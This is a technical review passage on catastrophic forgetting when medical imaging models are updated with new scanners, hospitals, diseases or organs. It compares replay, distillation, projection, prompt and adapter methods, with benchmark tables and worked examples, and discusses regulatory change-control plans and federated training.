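1. The backbone turns each training image into a feature vector. A clustering procedure groups the vectors of each dataset and keeps only the 10 cluster centres.
2. A kernel density estimate places a small bell-shaped curve on every stored centre. Drawing at random from these curves gives new vectors that resemble those of earlier datasets.
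3. The previous version of the classifier labels the artificial vectors, which make up half of every training batch.
4. Training also uses distillation from that previous version.

After four datasets, the method has stored 40 vectors and no images. Kumari and colleagues call this privacy-aware, though they do not report testing whether patient information can be recovered from the vectors.

The table gives final accuracy averaged over the four datasets, with backward transfer in brackets. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier datasets, measured after each later stage of training, so −39.1 means an average loss of 39.1 percentage points.

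| Backbone and training | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Average | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain | 56.1 (−39.1) | 66.1 (−36.2) | 59.8 (−29.3) | 58.8 (−35.7) | 60.2 (−35.1) | 87.9 |
| ResNet-50, replay | 68.7 (−11.8) | 79.4 (−5.7) | 83.3 (−3.8) | 80.2 (−5.2) | 77.9 (−6.6) | 87.9 |
| RetCCL, plain | 66.2 (−26.1) | 71.0 (−32.5) | 58.3 (−31.2) | 75.5 (−23.7) | 67.8 (−28.4) | 91.4 |
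| RetCCL, replay | 78.2 (−6.6) | 87.7 (−3.3) | 84.0 (−5.4) | 85.8 (−3.5) | 84.0 (−4.7) | 91.4 |
| CTransPath, plain | 57.5 (−35.5) | 78.3 (−21.7) | 71.9 (−26.6) | 66.6 (−32.3) | 68.6 (−29.0) | 92.1 |
| CTransPath, replay | 88.2 (−1.6) | 90.4 (−2.0) | 89.8 (−2.6) | 89.7 (−4.3) | 89.6 (−2.6) | 92.1 |
| UNI, plain | 78.3 (−16.0) | 86.8 (−10.2) | 79.7 (−20.2) | 76.4 (−22.0) | 80.3 (−17.1) | 92.8 |
| UNI, replay | 91.3 (−1.6) | 91.1 (−2.8) | 89.9 (−4.0) | 89.7 (−3.3) | 90.5 (−2.9) | 92.8 |

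With the two transformer backbones, replay brought accuracy to within about 2.5 points of joint training. Most of the benefit came from the artificial vectors. With CTransPath, average accuracy was 75.6% with distillation alone, 88.3% with the vectors alone, and 89.6% with both. Another method, which models the features as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, outperformed replay with ResNet-50, averaging 80.6%. Elastic weight consolidation hardly helped, raising UNI's average from 80.3% to 80.9%. Each test set had only 150 images, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

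### Does pretraining reduce forgetting or move it?

Better pretraining reduced forgetting of the blood-cell datasets. Under plain fine-tuning, ResNet-50 ended 27.7 points below joint training, while UNI ended 12.5 points below. Size and architecture may explain some of this gap, but RetCCL has the same architecture as ResNet-50 and still forgot less, with a backward transfer of −28.4 compared with −35.1 for ResNet-50.

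The pretrained backbone in this study was frozen, so its features could not change and all the forgetting took place in the added classifier layers. Joint training on the same features reached 88% to 93%, so the features still separated the three cell types at all four centres. The forgetting was therefore entirely shallow, in the sense used earlier for the probe experiments.

Forgetting can also be slight when the whole pretrained model is fine-tuned. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically evolving segment anything model with continuous learning for medical image segmentation*, fine-tuned the Segment Anything Model (SAM) on prostate MRI from six sites in turn. SAM segments whatever a user indicates, and it was pretrained on more than a billion outlines, mostly of everyday objects. Average forgetting was 0.75 points, and the final score was 91.6%, compared with 93.6% for joint training.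 However, SAM scored 85.2% before fine-tuning on any of these scans, so it had relatively little to learn from them that it could later forget.

The same researchers found a larger loss with MedSAM, a version of SAM adapted to medical images. They trained it to outline blood vessels in surgical images, adding new kinds of vessel in five stages. Its average score fell from 68.8% before this training to 63.2% afterwards, whereas training on all the same images together raised it to 76.0%. The usual formula for forgetting does not capture part of such a loss because it excludes the model's performance before the first stage.

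Other evidence suggests that some of the forgetting affects knowledge from pretraining. *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* (2025) tested pretrained models after medical fine-tuning by classifying images according to their nearest neighbours in feature space. The models had lost some of their earlier knowledge, and they lost more when the medical images differed more from the pretraining task. Models pretrained with labels lost less than those pretrained without them. A hospital may not need its model to recognise everyday objects, but the lost features might have helped the model handle images from the next scanner.

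The order of the training data can also matter during pretraining. In *Privacy-Aware Continual Self-Supervised Learning on Multi-Window Chest Computed Tomography for Domain-Shift Robustness*, a model was pretrained on two sets of chest CT images, one after the other. It detected COVID-19 best with one order and classified lung cancer best with the other. The study relates this to forgetting, since later training can overwrite features learned earlier.

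Large medical models also forget when updated. Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026) trained Alcmaeon, a model that reconstructs brain MRI scans, on more than 425,000 volumes and derived maps (*A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*). They trained it first on a mostly healthy population, then on four further groups in turn: healthy ageing, neurodegeneration, developmental and psychiatric conditions, and tumours. Its performance on earlier groups fell most after it was trained on the tumour scans.

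To limit this, the researchers ranked parts of the network by their activity and gradients on each group, then froze the most important ones. They measured pixel-level accuracy in decibels, where a fall of 10 means ten times the squared error. Peak forgetting was 5.9 decibels with plain fine-tuning, 10.2 with elastic weight consolidation and 0.03 with their method. However, freezing parts of the network reduced structural similarity, which the decibel scores don't show. Their method scored 0.810 on this measure, against 0.829 for plain fine-tuning, and 0.616 against 0.802 when the input format also changed.

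### Do similar sites forget less?

None of the studies reviewed here measured feature overlap between hospitals before training and compared it with later forgetting. The closest substitute is a transfer test, in which a model trained at one site is tested on images from another. González and colleagues assume that a model will forget less when the new data are more similar to the old data and when it already performs well on the new data.

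As a rough check, the table lists Vaish and colleagues' transfer scores beside the final scores that González and colleagues obtained with plain fine-tuning.

| Earlier dataset | Score of a model trained only on the last dataset (%) | Final score after the whole sequence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate: ISBI | 79.3 | 93.1 |
| Prostate: UCL | 67.3 | 85.2 |
| Prostate: I2CVB | 10.2 | 21.0 |
| Hippocampus: Dryad | 56.6 | 57.2 |
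| Hippocampus: HarP | 55.6 | 20.2 |

The prostate datasets follow the predicted order, but the hippocampus datasets do not. Their transfer scores were almost equal, yet HarP ended 37 points lower. HarP came first, so two datasets followed it instead of one. The prostate result is also partly circular, because a model that trains long enough on the last dataset will come to resemble one trained on that dataset alone, regardless of why the two sites differ.

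Transfer scores also depend on more than how similar two datasets are. A hippocampus model trained on HarP scored 87.8% on Dryad, but one trained on Dryad scored only 33.2% on HarP. Similarity is the same in both directions, so the difference must have another cause, probably the size and variety of the training data (HarP has 270 cases and Dryad has 50).

Gupta and colleagues' reverse experiments support the same conclusion. When they trained on Scanner B first and Scanner A second, the network kept its performance on Scanner B without any penalty, as long as it used the old running averages. They suggest this happened because Scanner A's dataset was larger and the two scanners' brightness values partly overlapped. Only the difference in dataset size can explain why one training order was safer than the other.

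Comparisons across more varied images give mixed results. Alcmaeon's largest losses came after training on tumour scans, which show the most distorted anatomy, but those scans were always last in the sequence. In *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity* (2026), a U-Net's Dice score fell to almost zero when MRI followed four datasets made up mostly of CT scans. *MedPEFT-CL* also reports more severe forgetting when a sequence moves between very different kinds of image.

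Saqib and colleagues found the opposite. With two pairs of blocks trainable, the model lost 63.8 points when moving from one MRI dataset to another, compared with 27.1 when moving from MRI to PET/CT. They treat the MRI comparison as exploratory, and the second MRI dataset had different labels. The result fits the earlier finding that overlap is harmful when shared features must serve a different purpose. In the blood-cell study, alternating between blood and bone marrow caused the least forgetting with UNI and CTransPath and the most with RetCCL, so the type of sample had no consistent effect.

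More direct support comes from methods that make features from different sites alike. SegReg pushes every dataset's features towards the same bell-shaped distribution and draws the features of each structure together. It reduced the average loss on earlier hippocampus datasets from 32.7 to 10.5 points and on prostate datasets from 8.1 to 5.1, but made no real difference on the heart scans (5.0 and 5.2). Ye, Lu and Yu (2025) align the features of stored old images with those of new ones and also report less forgetting across sites (*Dual-Alignment Knowledge Retention for Continual Medical Image Segmentation*).

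If overlap between sites were harmful in itself, these methods should have increased forgetting. Their success fits the prediction that overlap is harmless or helpful when the labels agree. But both methods also change other things. SegReg separates the structures more cleanly, and Ye and colleagues' method replays old images and keeps the network close to its earlier version. A better test would use frozen backbones like those in the blood-cell study, so that researchers could measure the overlap and label agreement of each pair of centres exactly before any training, and then see which predicts forgetting.

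### Updating an authorised product

Forgetting matters to regulators because they authorise a product based on tests that a later version might fail. Gupta and colleagues raise this problem in relation to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), writing that a model may no longer meet the required standard on its original test set after fine-tuning. In 2023, González and colleagues wrote that every adaptation of a deployed model required a new approval, though US and European authorities were working on rules for models that change over time.

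US law now allows a manufacturer to agree on such changes with the FDA in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the intended modifications, their risks, and how it will develop and test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The tests in such a plan can detect forgetting only if they include images from the older scanners and hospitals where the product is still in use.

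The closest thing to field evidence is a research tool that outlines the spinal cord on MRI. According to *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord*, the tool's developers built it with data from 75 sites and retrain it periodically as new kinds of scan and disease become available. They automatically compare the cord measurements from successive versions, which can reveal a change that an average Dice score would miss, such as a new version that draws every cord slightly thicker. They also used the latest version to update a reference database of healthy adults.

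None of the studies reviewed here documents catastrophic forgetting in a commercial imaging product in routine use. It may still happen, because a hospital would notice it only by testing each new version on older images with known answers.

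## Medical studies in which new diseases or organs are added

Adding a new disease, unlike adding a new scanner, lengthens a model's list of labels. The model then has to choose between old and new labels, although it never trains on images of both at the same time.

*LifeLonger* (Derakhshani, Najdenkoska et al., 2022), an early benchmark for disease classification, measured how much this choice matters. It used four datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images reduced to 28 × 28 pixels, and divided the labels in each dataset into four groups. A network trained on one group after another. In one version of the test, the network was told which group an image came from and chose between that group's two or three labels. In the other, it chose among all the labels in the dataset. The table gives accuracy after plain fine-tuning, with average forgetting in brackets.

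| Dataset | Group known (%) | Group unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (8 labels) | 88.5 (9.8) | 46.6 (68.3) |
| Colon tissue (9 labels) | 82.4 (12.6) | 32.3 (77.5) |
| Organs on CT (11 labels) | 89.2 (2.6) | 41.2 (54.2) |
| Kidney cells (8 labels) | 77.6 (12.1) | 21.6 (90.7) |

A model that recognised every image from the newest group and none from the older ones would score 25%, so the 21.6% for kidney cells means that the model recognised almost no images from the older groups. Part of the gap between the columns arises because the first test is easier, since a guess between two labels is right half the time. The rest of the gap suggests that the network could still tell many old classes from one another and that its errors came mainly from giving old images the new labels.

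Forgetting can also be severe when old and new labels do not compete in a shared output layer. Saqib and colleagues gave each of their three gynaecological datasets its own output layer. Plain fine-tuning on the whole sequence still lowered Dice scores on the first two datasets by an average of 75.3 points, erasing nearly everything the model had learned about them. The datasets differed in target and often in type of scan, so the shared features probably changed too much for the old output layers to use.

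### How an old class is lost

The loss begins in the classifier. It gives each label a score, w · h + b, where h is the image's feature vector and w and b are the label's weights and bias. It then converts the scores into probabilities. When the model trains on an image of a new disease, with features h, a step of size η makes two changes:

1. It subtracts η × p(old) × h from an old label's weights and η × p(old) from its bias, where p(old) is the probability the model gave that label.
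2. It adds η × (1 − p(new)) × h to the new label's weights and η × (1 − p(new)) to its bias.

Now take an image of the old disease, with features h′. If there is only one old and one new label, the old label's lead over the new one shrinks by

2η × p(old) × (h · h′ + 1)

The product h · h′ is the feature overlap of the two images. The 1 comes from the biases, which affect every image equally. The lesions used earlier had features (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so their overlap is 1. If η is 0.1 and p(old) is 0.9, the lead shrinks by 0.36. If the lesions had no features in common, it would still shrink by 0.18. Half of the reduction in this example therefore comes from the biases rather than the overlap. In joint training, images of the old disease would push the scores back, but this training includes no such images.

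Features also shift as a model learns new classes. *Balancing the Causal Effects in Class-Incremental Learning*, a 2024 study of general image classification, tracked the distance between each class's average features and the vector that represents the class in the classifier. This distance shrank for new classes as the model learned them and grew for old classes as it forgot them. The features of new classes can also end up in regions that old classes occupied, and Hao and colleagues attribute overlap in medical models to this.

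A model can also confuse old and new classes without forgetting anything. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey, uses the term inter-task confusion for classes that a network cannot separate because it never had to learn the difference. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Distillation to Reduce Class Confusion in Continual Learning*, illustrate it with photographs of people. A model that learns "baby" alongside unrelated classes needs to learn only roughly what a baby looks like, which is not enough to distinguish babies from girls when "girl" is added later.

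Learning new classes can also teach a model distinctions it lacked. *Leveraging Old Knowledge to Continually Learn New Classes in Medical Images* (2023) describes two images of dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth with a white patch at its centre. A model trained on five skin conditions relied on areas outside the patch and misclassified both images. After it was trained on two more conditions, it relied on the relevant areas and its predictions improved.

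### Replay of stored images

Replay addresses the cause most directly, because it puts old and new images into the same training batches. iCaRL, which Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues introduced in 2017, works as follows:

1. After each stage, it stores a few images per class, chosen so that their average feature vector is close to the average for the whole class. The total is fixed, so a memory of 2,000 images holds 200 per class for ten classes and 20 per class for a hundred.
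2. In the next stage, the network trains on the new images and the stored ones, and also learns to reproduce its earlier outputs.
3. To classify an image, iCaRL ignores the output layer. It calculates the average features of each class's stored images and chooses the class whose average is nearest.

The last step removes the bias towards new labels, since having many recent training images gives a class no advantage. It also adjusts as the features change, because the current network recalculates the averages. But it cannot separate two classes whose features overlap. Derakhshani and colleagues found that iCaRL was the most accurate of five methods on all four datasets when the group was unknown. When they trained on the four datasets in succession, iCaRL reached 50.8%, compared with 93.3% for joint training.

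DER++ (the letters stand for dark experience replay), from Pietro Buzzega and colleagues in 2020, stores each old image with its label and the scores the network gave it at the time. Training minimises

new-image loss + α × ‖stored scores − current scores‖² + β × loss on stored labels

Here α and β set the strength of the two added terms. If the stored scores for an image are (4, 1) and the current ones are (3, 2), the squared difference is 1 + 1 = 2. Scores hold more information than a label because they show which other classes the image resembled. DER++ fills its memory by reservoir sampling, which gives every image seen so far the same chance of being in memory.

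Replay can teach a network to separate overlapping classes, but a few stored images are a poor guide to the boundary between them. *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning* (2024) tested whether this matters more for classes that look alike. A network learned 50 classes of everyday images and then 50 others, with replay. The researchers used the network's features to measure how similar each old class was to the later ones before the second half of the training, so forgetting could not have produced the overlap. Old classes that were more similar to later ones were forgotten more, as the overlap claim predicts. The classes may have differed in other ways, though, such as how hard they were to recognise from the start.

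### Distillation

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem developed, needs no old images. It keeps a copy of the old model, runs the new images through it, and trains the new model to give similar probabilities for the old labels. The added loss for one image is

−Σ qⱼ × log q̂ⱼ

where qⱼ is the old model's probability for old label j and q̂ⱼ is the new model's. Before converting scores to probabilities, both models divide them by a "temperature" T, which makes small probabilities more visible. Scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 1, but 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 2.

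In the usual version, the sum covers only the old labels, so the loss preserves the relative order of the old diseases but doesn't stop a new one from outscoring them all. Suppose the old model scores an image 2 and 0 for two old diseases, and the new model gives the same two scores and a score of 5 for a new disease. The old scores match exactly, but the new model now ranks the new disease first.

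Distillation also depends on overlap, because new images reveal how the old model behaves only in the parts of feature space they occupy. If they look nothing like the old images, the old model's outputs for them provide little information about what to preserve. The outputs are informative when the old and new images are very similar, but training on the new labels then pushes the same features in a different direction.

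LwF has performed poorly in medical studies. In LifeLonger, it scored 43.7% on blood cells and 21.5% on kidney cells when the group was unknown, no better than plain fine-tuning. Separate output layers remove the competition from new labels, but LwF still lost an average of 50.0 to 75.4 Dice points, depending on the temperature, in the gynaecological sequence of Saqib and colleagues. Replaying 10% of the old cases reduced the loss to 21.4 points, and replaying 25% reduced it to 8.2.

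Zhong and colleagues tried to make LwF work better on classes that look alike, using everyday photographs. For each new class, they found the old class with the closest average features. They trained a temporary "expert" network on the new classes and these neighbours, then distilled the outputs of both the expert and the old model into the main model. Adding this step to four existing methods raised accuracy by about 2 to 5 percentage points at each stage. The expert needs some stored images of the old classes, so this version loses LwF's main advantage of not needing any.

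### Gradient projection

Projection methods restrict the direction of each update so that it cannot affect old images. For one layer of the network, the procedure is:

1. After training on the old classes, run some of their images through the network and record the feature vectors entering the layer.
2. Find the few perpendicular directions along which these vectors mainly vary, and store the directions.
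3. During later training, subtract from every weight update the part that lies along the stored directions.

An update built from the remaining part has no effect on inputs made up entirely of the stored directions. Learning slows as overlap increases, as it does under the similar restriction in Feng and colleagues' removal method, so projection protects an old disease by making similar diseases hard to learn. The stored directions also accumulate. If a layer with 512 dimensions reserves 100 of them at each stage, only 12 are left after five stages.

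There is little medical evidence on how well projection works. In *Continual Learning in Medical Imaging*, a review in ACM Computing Surveys, Qazi, Hashmi and colleagues (2026) mention a study that used it to update weights only in directions perpendicular to those important for earlier tasks. The study also used replay, so its results would not show what projection achieves alone.

### Frozen backbones with prompts or adapters

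Another approach leaves a large pretrained network unchanged and trains only small additions to it. Most versions use a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. A prompt is a set of extra tokens, learned in training, that changes how the frozen network processes the image. Three methods differ mainly in how they choose prompts:

- **L2P** keeps a pool of prompts, each with a vector called a key. It runs the image through the frozen network, compares the resulting features with the keys, and uses the prompts whose keys point in the most similar directions.
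- **DualPrompt** uses one general prompt for all images and one expert prompt for each training stage, chosen in the same way.
- **CODA-Prompt** mixes many prompt components in proportions that depend on the image. It adds a penalty that pushes the components towards perpendicular directions.

Freezing the network stops its features from drifting, but it also preserves any initial overlap between the features of an old disease and a new one. Prompts can change the features that reach the classifier, but choosing the right prompt depends on the frozen features. If a new disease looks like an old one, the model may select the wrong expert prompt, so the overlap causes an error before classification.

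Adapters are small trainable modules inside the frozen network. A common type, called LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a matrix of 768 × 768 numbers, two matrices of 768 × 8 and 8 × 768 need 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. According to *CL-LoRA* (2025), earlier methods kept the adapters of successive stages perpendicular to limit interference. CL-LoRA combines stage-specific adapters with a shared one, in which one of the two matrices stays fixed. A medical method that Qazi and colleagues describe gives each group of diseases its own adapter and output layer, with an extra label for all earlier diseases so the model can reject images from another group.

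Two diseases can have nearly the same features even if their prompts or adapters are separate. *UniPrompt-CL* (2025) reports results consistent with limited overlap between the prompts it added at successive stages, in models for retinal and skin images, but this result concerns the prompts, not the disease features. Suitable backbones are also harder to find in medicine because few large models have medical pretraining, as *Bi-CRCL* (2026) notes.

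### Ten methods on colon tissue

*Continual Learning for Histopathology Image Classification in Class-Incremental Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Ralescu, 2026) compared ten methods on 100,000 microscope images of colon tissue. The models learned nine labels in three stages: first fat, background and debris; then lymphocytes, mucus and smooth muscle; and finally normal lining, tumour and the connective tissue around a cancer (stroma). The table gives the best setting for the replay and prompt methods.

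| Method | Approach | Accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | Replay of images and labels | 95.07 | 7.15 |
| DER++ | Replay of images, labels and scores | 94.77 | 3.66 |
| DER | Replay of images and scores | 93.99 | 5.66 |
| DualPrompt | Prompts | 88.97 | 7.70 |
| CODA-Prompt | Prompts | 84.35 | 9.82 |
| L2P | Prompts | 83.38 | 11.42 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Penalty on weight changes | 29.66 | 94.21 |
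| Online elastic weight consolidation | Penalty on weight changes | 29.62 | 74.51 |
| DyTox | Network that grows at each stage | 25.09 | 8.59 |
| LwF | Distillation | 16.88 | 99.77 |

LwF scored below 33%, which is what a model would score if it could classify only the last three tissues. It forgot the earlier tissues almost completely, so its average implies that it classified only about half of the newest images correctly. DyTox, by contrast, forgot little because it had learned little.

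DER++ was more accurate than DualPrompt, but it took 17 hours 44 minutes to train and used 53 GB of GPU memory, compared with 55 minutes and 7.6 GB for DualPrompt. Most of the difference in time came from the number of passes through the data, which was 50 for DER++ and 5 for DualPrompt. Each pass also took about twice as long with DER++. When DER++ was trained for only 20 passes, its accuracy fell to 75.7% and varied widely between runs.

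The comparison does not isolate the effect of replay. DER++ trained all of a ResNet-18, while DualPrompt used a larger, frozen transformer pretrained on everyday photographs. Each method ran only three times, and the difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Forgetting also explains less than half of DualPrompt's 5.8-point disadvantage. It forgot 4.04 points more than DER++ on the first two stages, which lowers its average over three stages by 2.7 points. The other 3.1 points must come from learning the tissues less well in the first place. Results on a second dataset, with 7,180 images from 50 patients, support this. Forgetting was almost equal, at 1.77 points for DER++ and 1.53 for DualPrompt, but DER++ was still about 4 points more accurate.

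Image preparation mattered as much as the choice between these two methods. Wu and colleagues got their best results by standardising colours with the tissue dataset's own average and spread. Using the standard values for everyday photographs instead lowered DER++ to 53.3%. A method for correcting staining differences lowered DualPrompt to 65.7%, perhaps because it removed colour differences that help identify tissues.

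### Do the errors fall on look-alike tissues?

The table shows the percentage of each tissue's images that the final models recognised. The published table labels these values as precision, but they match the study's counts of correctly recognised images, so its column headings appear to be swapped.

| Stage | Tissue | DualPrompt | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fat | 98 | 98 |
| 1 | Background | 94 | 95 |
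| 1 | Debris | 75 | 84 |
| 2 | Lymphocytes | 99 | 98 |
| 2 | Mucus | 91 | 98 |
| 2 | Smooth muscle | 92 | 95 |
| 3 | Normal lining | 82 | 99 |
| 3 | Stroma | 90 | 96 |
| 3 | Tumour | 81 | 99 |

DER++ performed worst on debris, and so did DualPrompt among the old tissues. Performance on fat and background, which the models learned at the same time as debris, hardly dropped, so how early a tissue was learned does not alone explain the loss. Wu and colleagues report that DualPrompt often labelled debris as smooth muscle or stroma, which it learned later, and they describe the tissues involved in the main errors as visually related. This fits the prediction that performance on an old class drops most when new classes resemble it.

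But DualPrompt also mistook tumour for debris. It missed 267 of 1,433 tumour images, although it had learned tumour last and so had no later training that could cause forgetting. These errors may reflect weak learning of the new label, or a real ambiguity, since dying tumours contain debris.

The models rarely confused normal lining with tumour, which is the distinction that matters most to a patient. DualPrompt made 3 such errors in 2,310 images and DER++ made 13. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning both tissues in the same stage helped. The main confusions they name for DualPrompt all involve tissues from different stages, which is the pattern inter-task confusion would produce. This suggests that a hospital adding a disease should include images of its closest look-alikes in the same round of training.

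Two of DualPrompt's three errors were tumours labelled as normal. The top probabilities were 39% and 33%, so software that checks for low confidence could have referred these images to a pathologist. Such a check might have missed the third error, a normal image that the model gave a 55% probability of tumour and a 0.06% probability of being normal.

These results do not settle whether feature overlap caused the forgetting. Wu and colleagues did not measure the distance between tissues in feature space. Their ten methods also did not include joint training, which would have shown how often a model confuses these tissues without forgetting. None of the other medical studies in this section relates such a distance to how much each class was forgotten. The frozen-backbone test suggested earlier for comparing hospitals would work for diseases too.

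### New organs in segmentation

Segmentation adds a complication because organs the model has already learned usually appear in the new images. Suppose a model can outline the liver, and a hospital trains it on abdominal scans in which experts have marked only the pancreas. The liver is visible in every scan but is labeled as background. The old and new data then have the same features but require opposite outputs, which is the worst case in the theories above.

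One remedy is to correct the labels by having the old model outline the liver on the new scans. The new model is then trained on these outlines as if an expert had drawn them. The shared features must now produce the same output as before, so the overlap becomes helpful. *A Continual Learning-driven Model for Accurate and Generalizable Segmentation* (2025) describes CSCLIP, a method for abdominal organs that uses such pseudo-labels. Any mistakes the old model makes carry over to the new one.

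The 2025 study uses a different method for whole-body CT. Its model, CL-Net, has one shared encoder, which turns a scan into features, and separate decoder heads, which outline the organs. The encoder is frozen after the first stage. Each new organ gets a new head, and heads for organs missing from the current dataset are also frozen. Because the encoder and these heads don't change, they produce the same output for a given scan as before, so these heads cannot forget. If the new data include an organ the model already knows, its head continues to train and could still forget. The frozen encoder also cannot learn new features for an organ that its first dataset did not prepare it for, and the model grows with every organ. Qazi and colleagues report that an earlier system of this kind, which covered 143 organs, removed unneeded parts of the network to control its size.

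Qazi and colleagues also describe a method designed to reduce feature overlap directly. It stores an average feature vector for each organ, keeps the features of old organs close to their stored averages, and pushes the features of new organs away from all of those averages.

Models often have to learn new organs and adapt to new hospitals at the same time. *FGCARL*, from November 2026, gives the example of a model that outlines one part of a brain tumour from three types of MRI scan, then must outline three structures from four types of scan at another site. The method aligns the features of successive datasets and penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier, without storing any images. It outperformed earlier methods in six cross-institution tasks. Aligning features increases overlap, which should help for structures whose labels stay the same but could do harm where a new structure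 resembles an old one. The weight penalty may offset this harm, so the overall gain does not isolate the effect of alignment.

### How far the benchmarks carry over to hospitals

Of the 67 medical studies that Qazi and colleagues reviewed, more than half relied on regularisation, a category that includes weight penalties and distillation. These methods store no images and need little computing, but they cope worst with the addition of new labels. The reviewers conclude that they often deteriorate over time, especially when the tasks are very different. In the colon-tissue comparison, the three methods of this type forgot almost everything except the newest labels.

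The "practical analysis" in the review's title discusses what hospitals need and includes no new experiments. The review's main criticism is that studies are hard to compare. MedMNIST, the most common source of data, has no standard division into stages, and even a small change in the order of the stages can alter the results considerably. Its images are also so small that the reviewers question whether good results on them would carry over to clinical use.

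Many methods also assume a known boundary between one dataset and the next, but a hospital's patient population may age gradually. Computing power is also limited, because models often have to run on site to keep patient data there. DER++ uses 53 GB of memory, which would make it a poor fit for such a hospital regardless of its accuracy.

### The privacy cost of replay and its substitutes

Replay protects best against forgetting in these studies, but privacy rules may forbid storing the images it needs. Storing fewer images reduces the privacy risk but weakens the protection. When Wu and colleagues cut the memory of DER++ from 500 images to 200, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 90.9% and forgetting rose from 3.7 to 9.7 points, which was more than with DualPrompt, a method that stored no images.

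Choosing stored images more carefully can make a small memory more useful. *EndoCIL* (2025), a method for endoscopy, chooses images to store based on how varied they are and how well they represent their class. It also corrects for the imbalance between old and new classes and for the classifier's bias towards new ones.

Generated images avoid the need to store the originals, but *Generative Feature Replay For Class-Incremental Learning* (2020) points out that image generators need large training sets and may miss the details that distinguish one class from another. In medicine, a diagnosis may depend entirely on those details. One segmentation system described in Qazi and colleagues' review generates both images and outlines, then filters out poor ones. *FGCARL* adds that a generator may reproduce information about the patients whose images it learned from, so artificial images are not necessarily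 anonymous.

Some methods work backwards from the trained classifier to create an artificial image for each old class, without a separate generator, then mix these images with the new ones. *CCSI* (2024), which also works without stored data, used four MedMNIST datasets and a more realistic collection of heart ultrasound images. These artificial images can contain only what the classifier had learned. If the classifier never needed a certain detail to recognise an old disease, the image may lack that detail, even when it would distinguish the disease from a similar new one.

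Replaying feature vectors is easier because they are much smaller than images. But the network that produces them must stay nearly the same, since old vectors lose their meaning when the feature space changes. *Generative Feature Replay* therefore uses distillation to keep the features stable, while the white-blood-cell study described earlier froze its backbone. That study came close to joint training, which is the strongest medical result here for a substitute for old data. However, its labels never changed, so the artificial vectors were not needed to separate an old disease from a new one.

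## Experiments with simulated hospital federations

In a federation, old images usually remain available because each hospital keeps its own and can train on them again in later rounds. The shared model can still forget because each hospital trains it only on local images. How it forgets depends on whether the hospitals train one model in turn or each train a copy at the same time.

### Serial transfer and averaging

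Serial weight transfer, which Ken Chang and colleagues described in 2018, needs no central server. One hospital trains the model and passes it to the next, and the cycle repeats. This suits hospitals that have very different connection speeds or do not want a third party in control. But because training is sequential, the model performs best on data from whichever hospital trained it last. In *Cyclical Weight Consolidation* (2024), Song, Wang and Wang divided handwritten digits and everyday photographs unevenly among four simulated clients. Early in training, accuracy on a client's own test images rose as high as 100% during its turn, then fell very low when the model moved on.

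In federated averaging, forgetting happens within each round. Arya, Ayromlou and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Impression for Learning with Distributed Heterogeneous Data*, tracked each client's copy of a blood-cell classifier during local training and found that its accuracy on the other clients' images fell sharply. *FedHST* describes the underlying process, called client drift. When clients train for several passes between averages, their copies move towards different solutions, which the server then has to combine.

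Both routes appear in a small example where hospital A has only pneumonia cases and hospital B has only lung tumours. The model's score is the sum of the weights of the features it detects, and should be +1 for pneumonia and −1 for a tumour. Both diseases cast a shadow on the X-ray, with a blurred edge for pneumonia and a sharp edge for a tumour. With the features in the order shadow, blurred edge, sharp edge, pneumonia is (1, 1, 0) and a tumour is (1, 0, 1). The weights start at zero, and each hospital makes the smallest change that gives its own image the right score.

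1. Hospital A's training gives the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0).
2. In serial transfer, hospital B continues from there and arrives at (−0.25, 0.5, −0.75).
3. In averaging, hospital B starts from zero as well and arrives at (−0.5, 0, −0.5). The average of the two copies is (0, 0.25, −0.25).

| | Pneumonia score (target +1) | Tumour score (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Serial: after hospital A | 1 | 0.5 |
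| Serial: after hospital B | 0.25 | −1 |
| Averaging: hospital A's copy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Averaging: hospital B's copy | −0.5 | −1 |
| Averaging: average of the copies | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Each copy gets the other hospital's disease wrong. Their average has the right sign for both diseases, but only a quarter of the right strength. In the next round, hospital A's copy starts with a tumour score of −0.25 and ends at +0.125, so it has forgotten tumours again. In this example, both procedures reach the correct weights, (0, 1, −1), after enough rounds. Real networks don't always do this. On the everyday photographs, Song and colleagues' serially trained model became less accurate as training went on.

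Feature overlap in this example can be measured by c, the cosine of the angle between the two hospitals' images in feature space, which is 0.5 here. If their feature vectors have the same length, the first average gives each image (1 + c)/2 of its target score when the diagnoses are the same and (1 − c)/2 when they are opposite.

| Overlap c | Score kept, same diagnosis | Score kept, opposite diagnoses |
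|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Feature overlap protects knowledge when hospitals share a disease, because their updates reinforce each other, but it does harm when similar images have different labels. For example, hospital A's model learns that a shadow means pneumonia and hospital B's learns that it means a tumour, because neither hospital has an image that would correct the error.

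Zero feature overlap completely prevented forgetting in the frozen-feature model of sequential training, but in a federation of two hospitals, averaging still halves what the model learned from only one of them. If only one of ten equally large hospitals had the disease, a tenth of what the model learned from its cases would remain after the first round.

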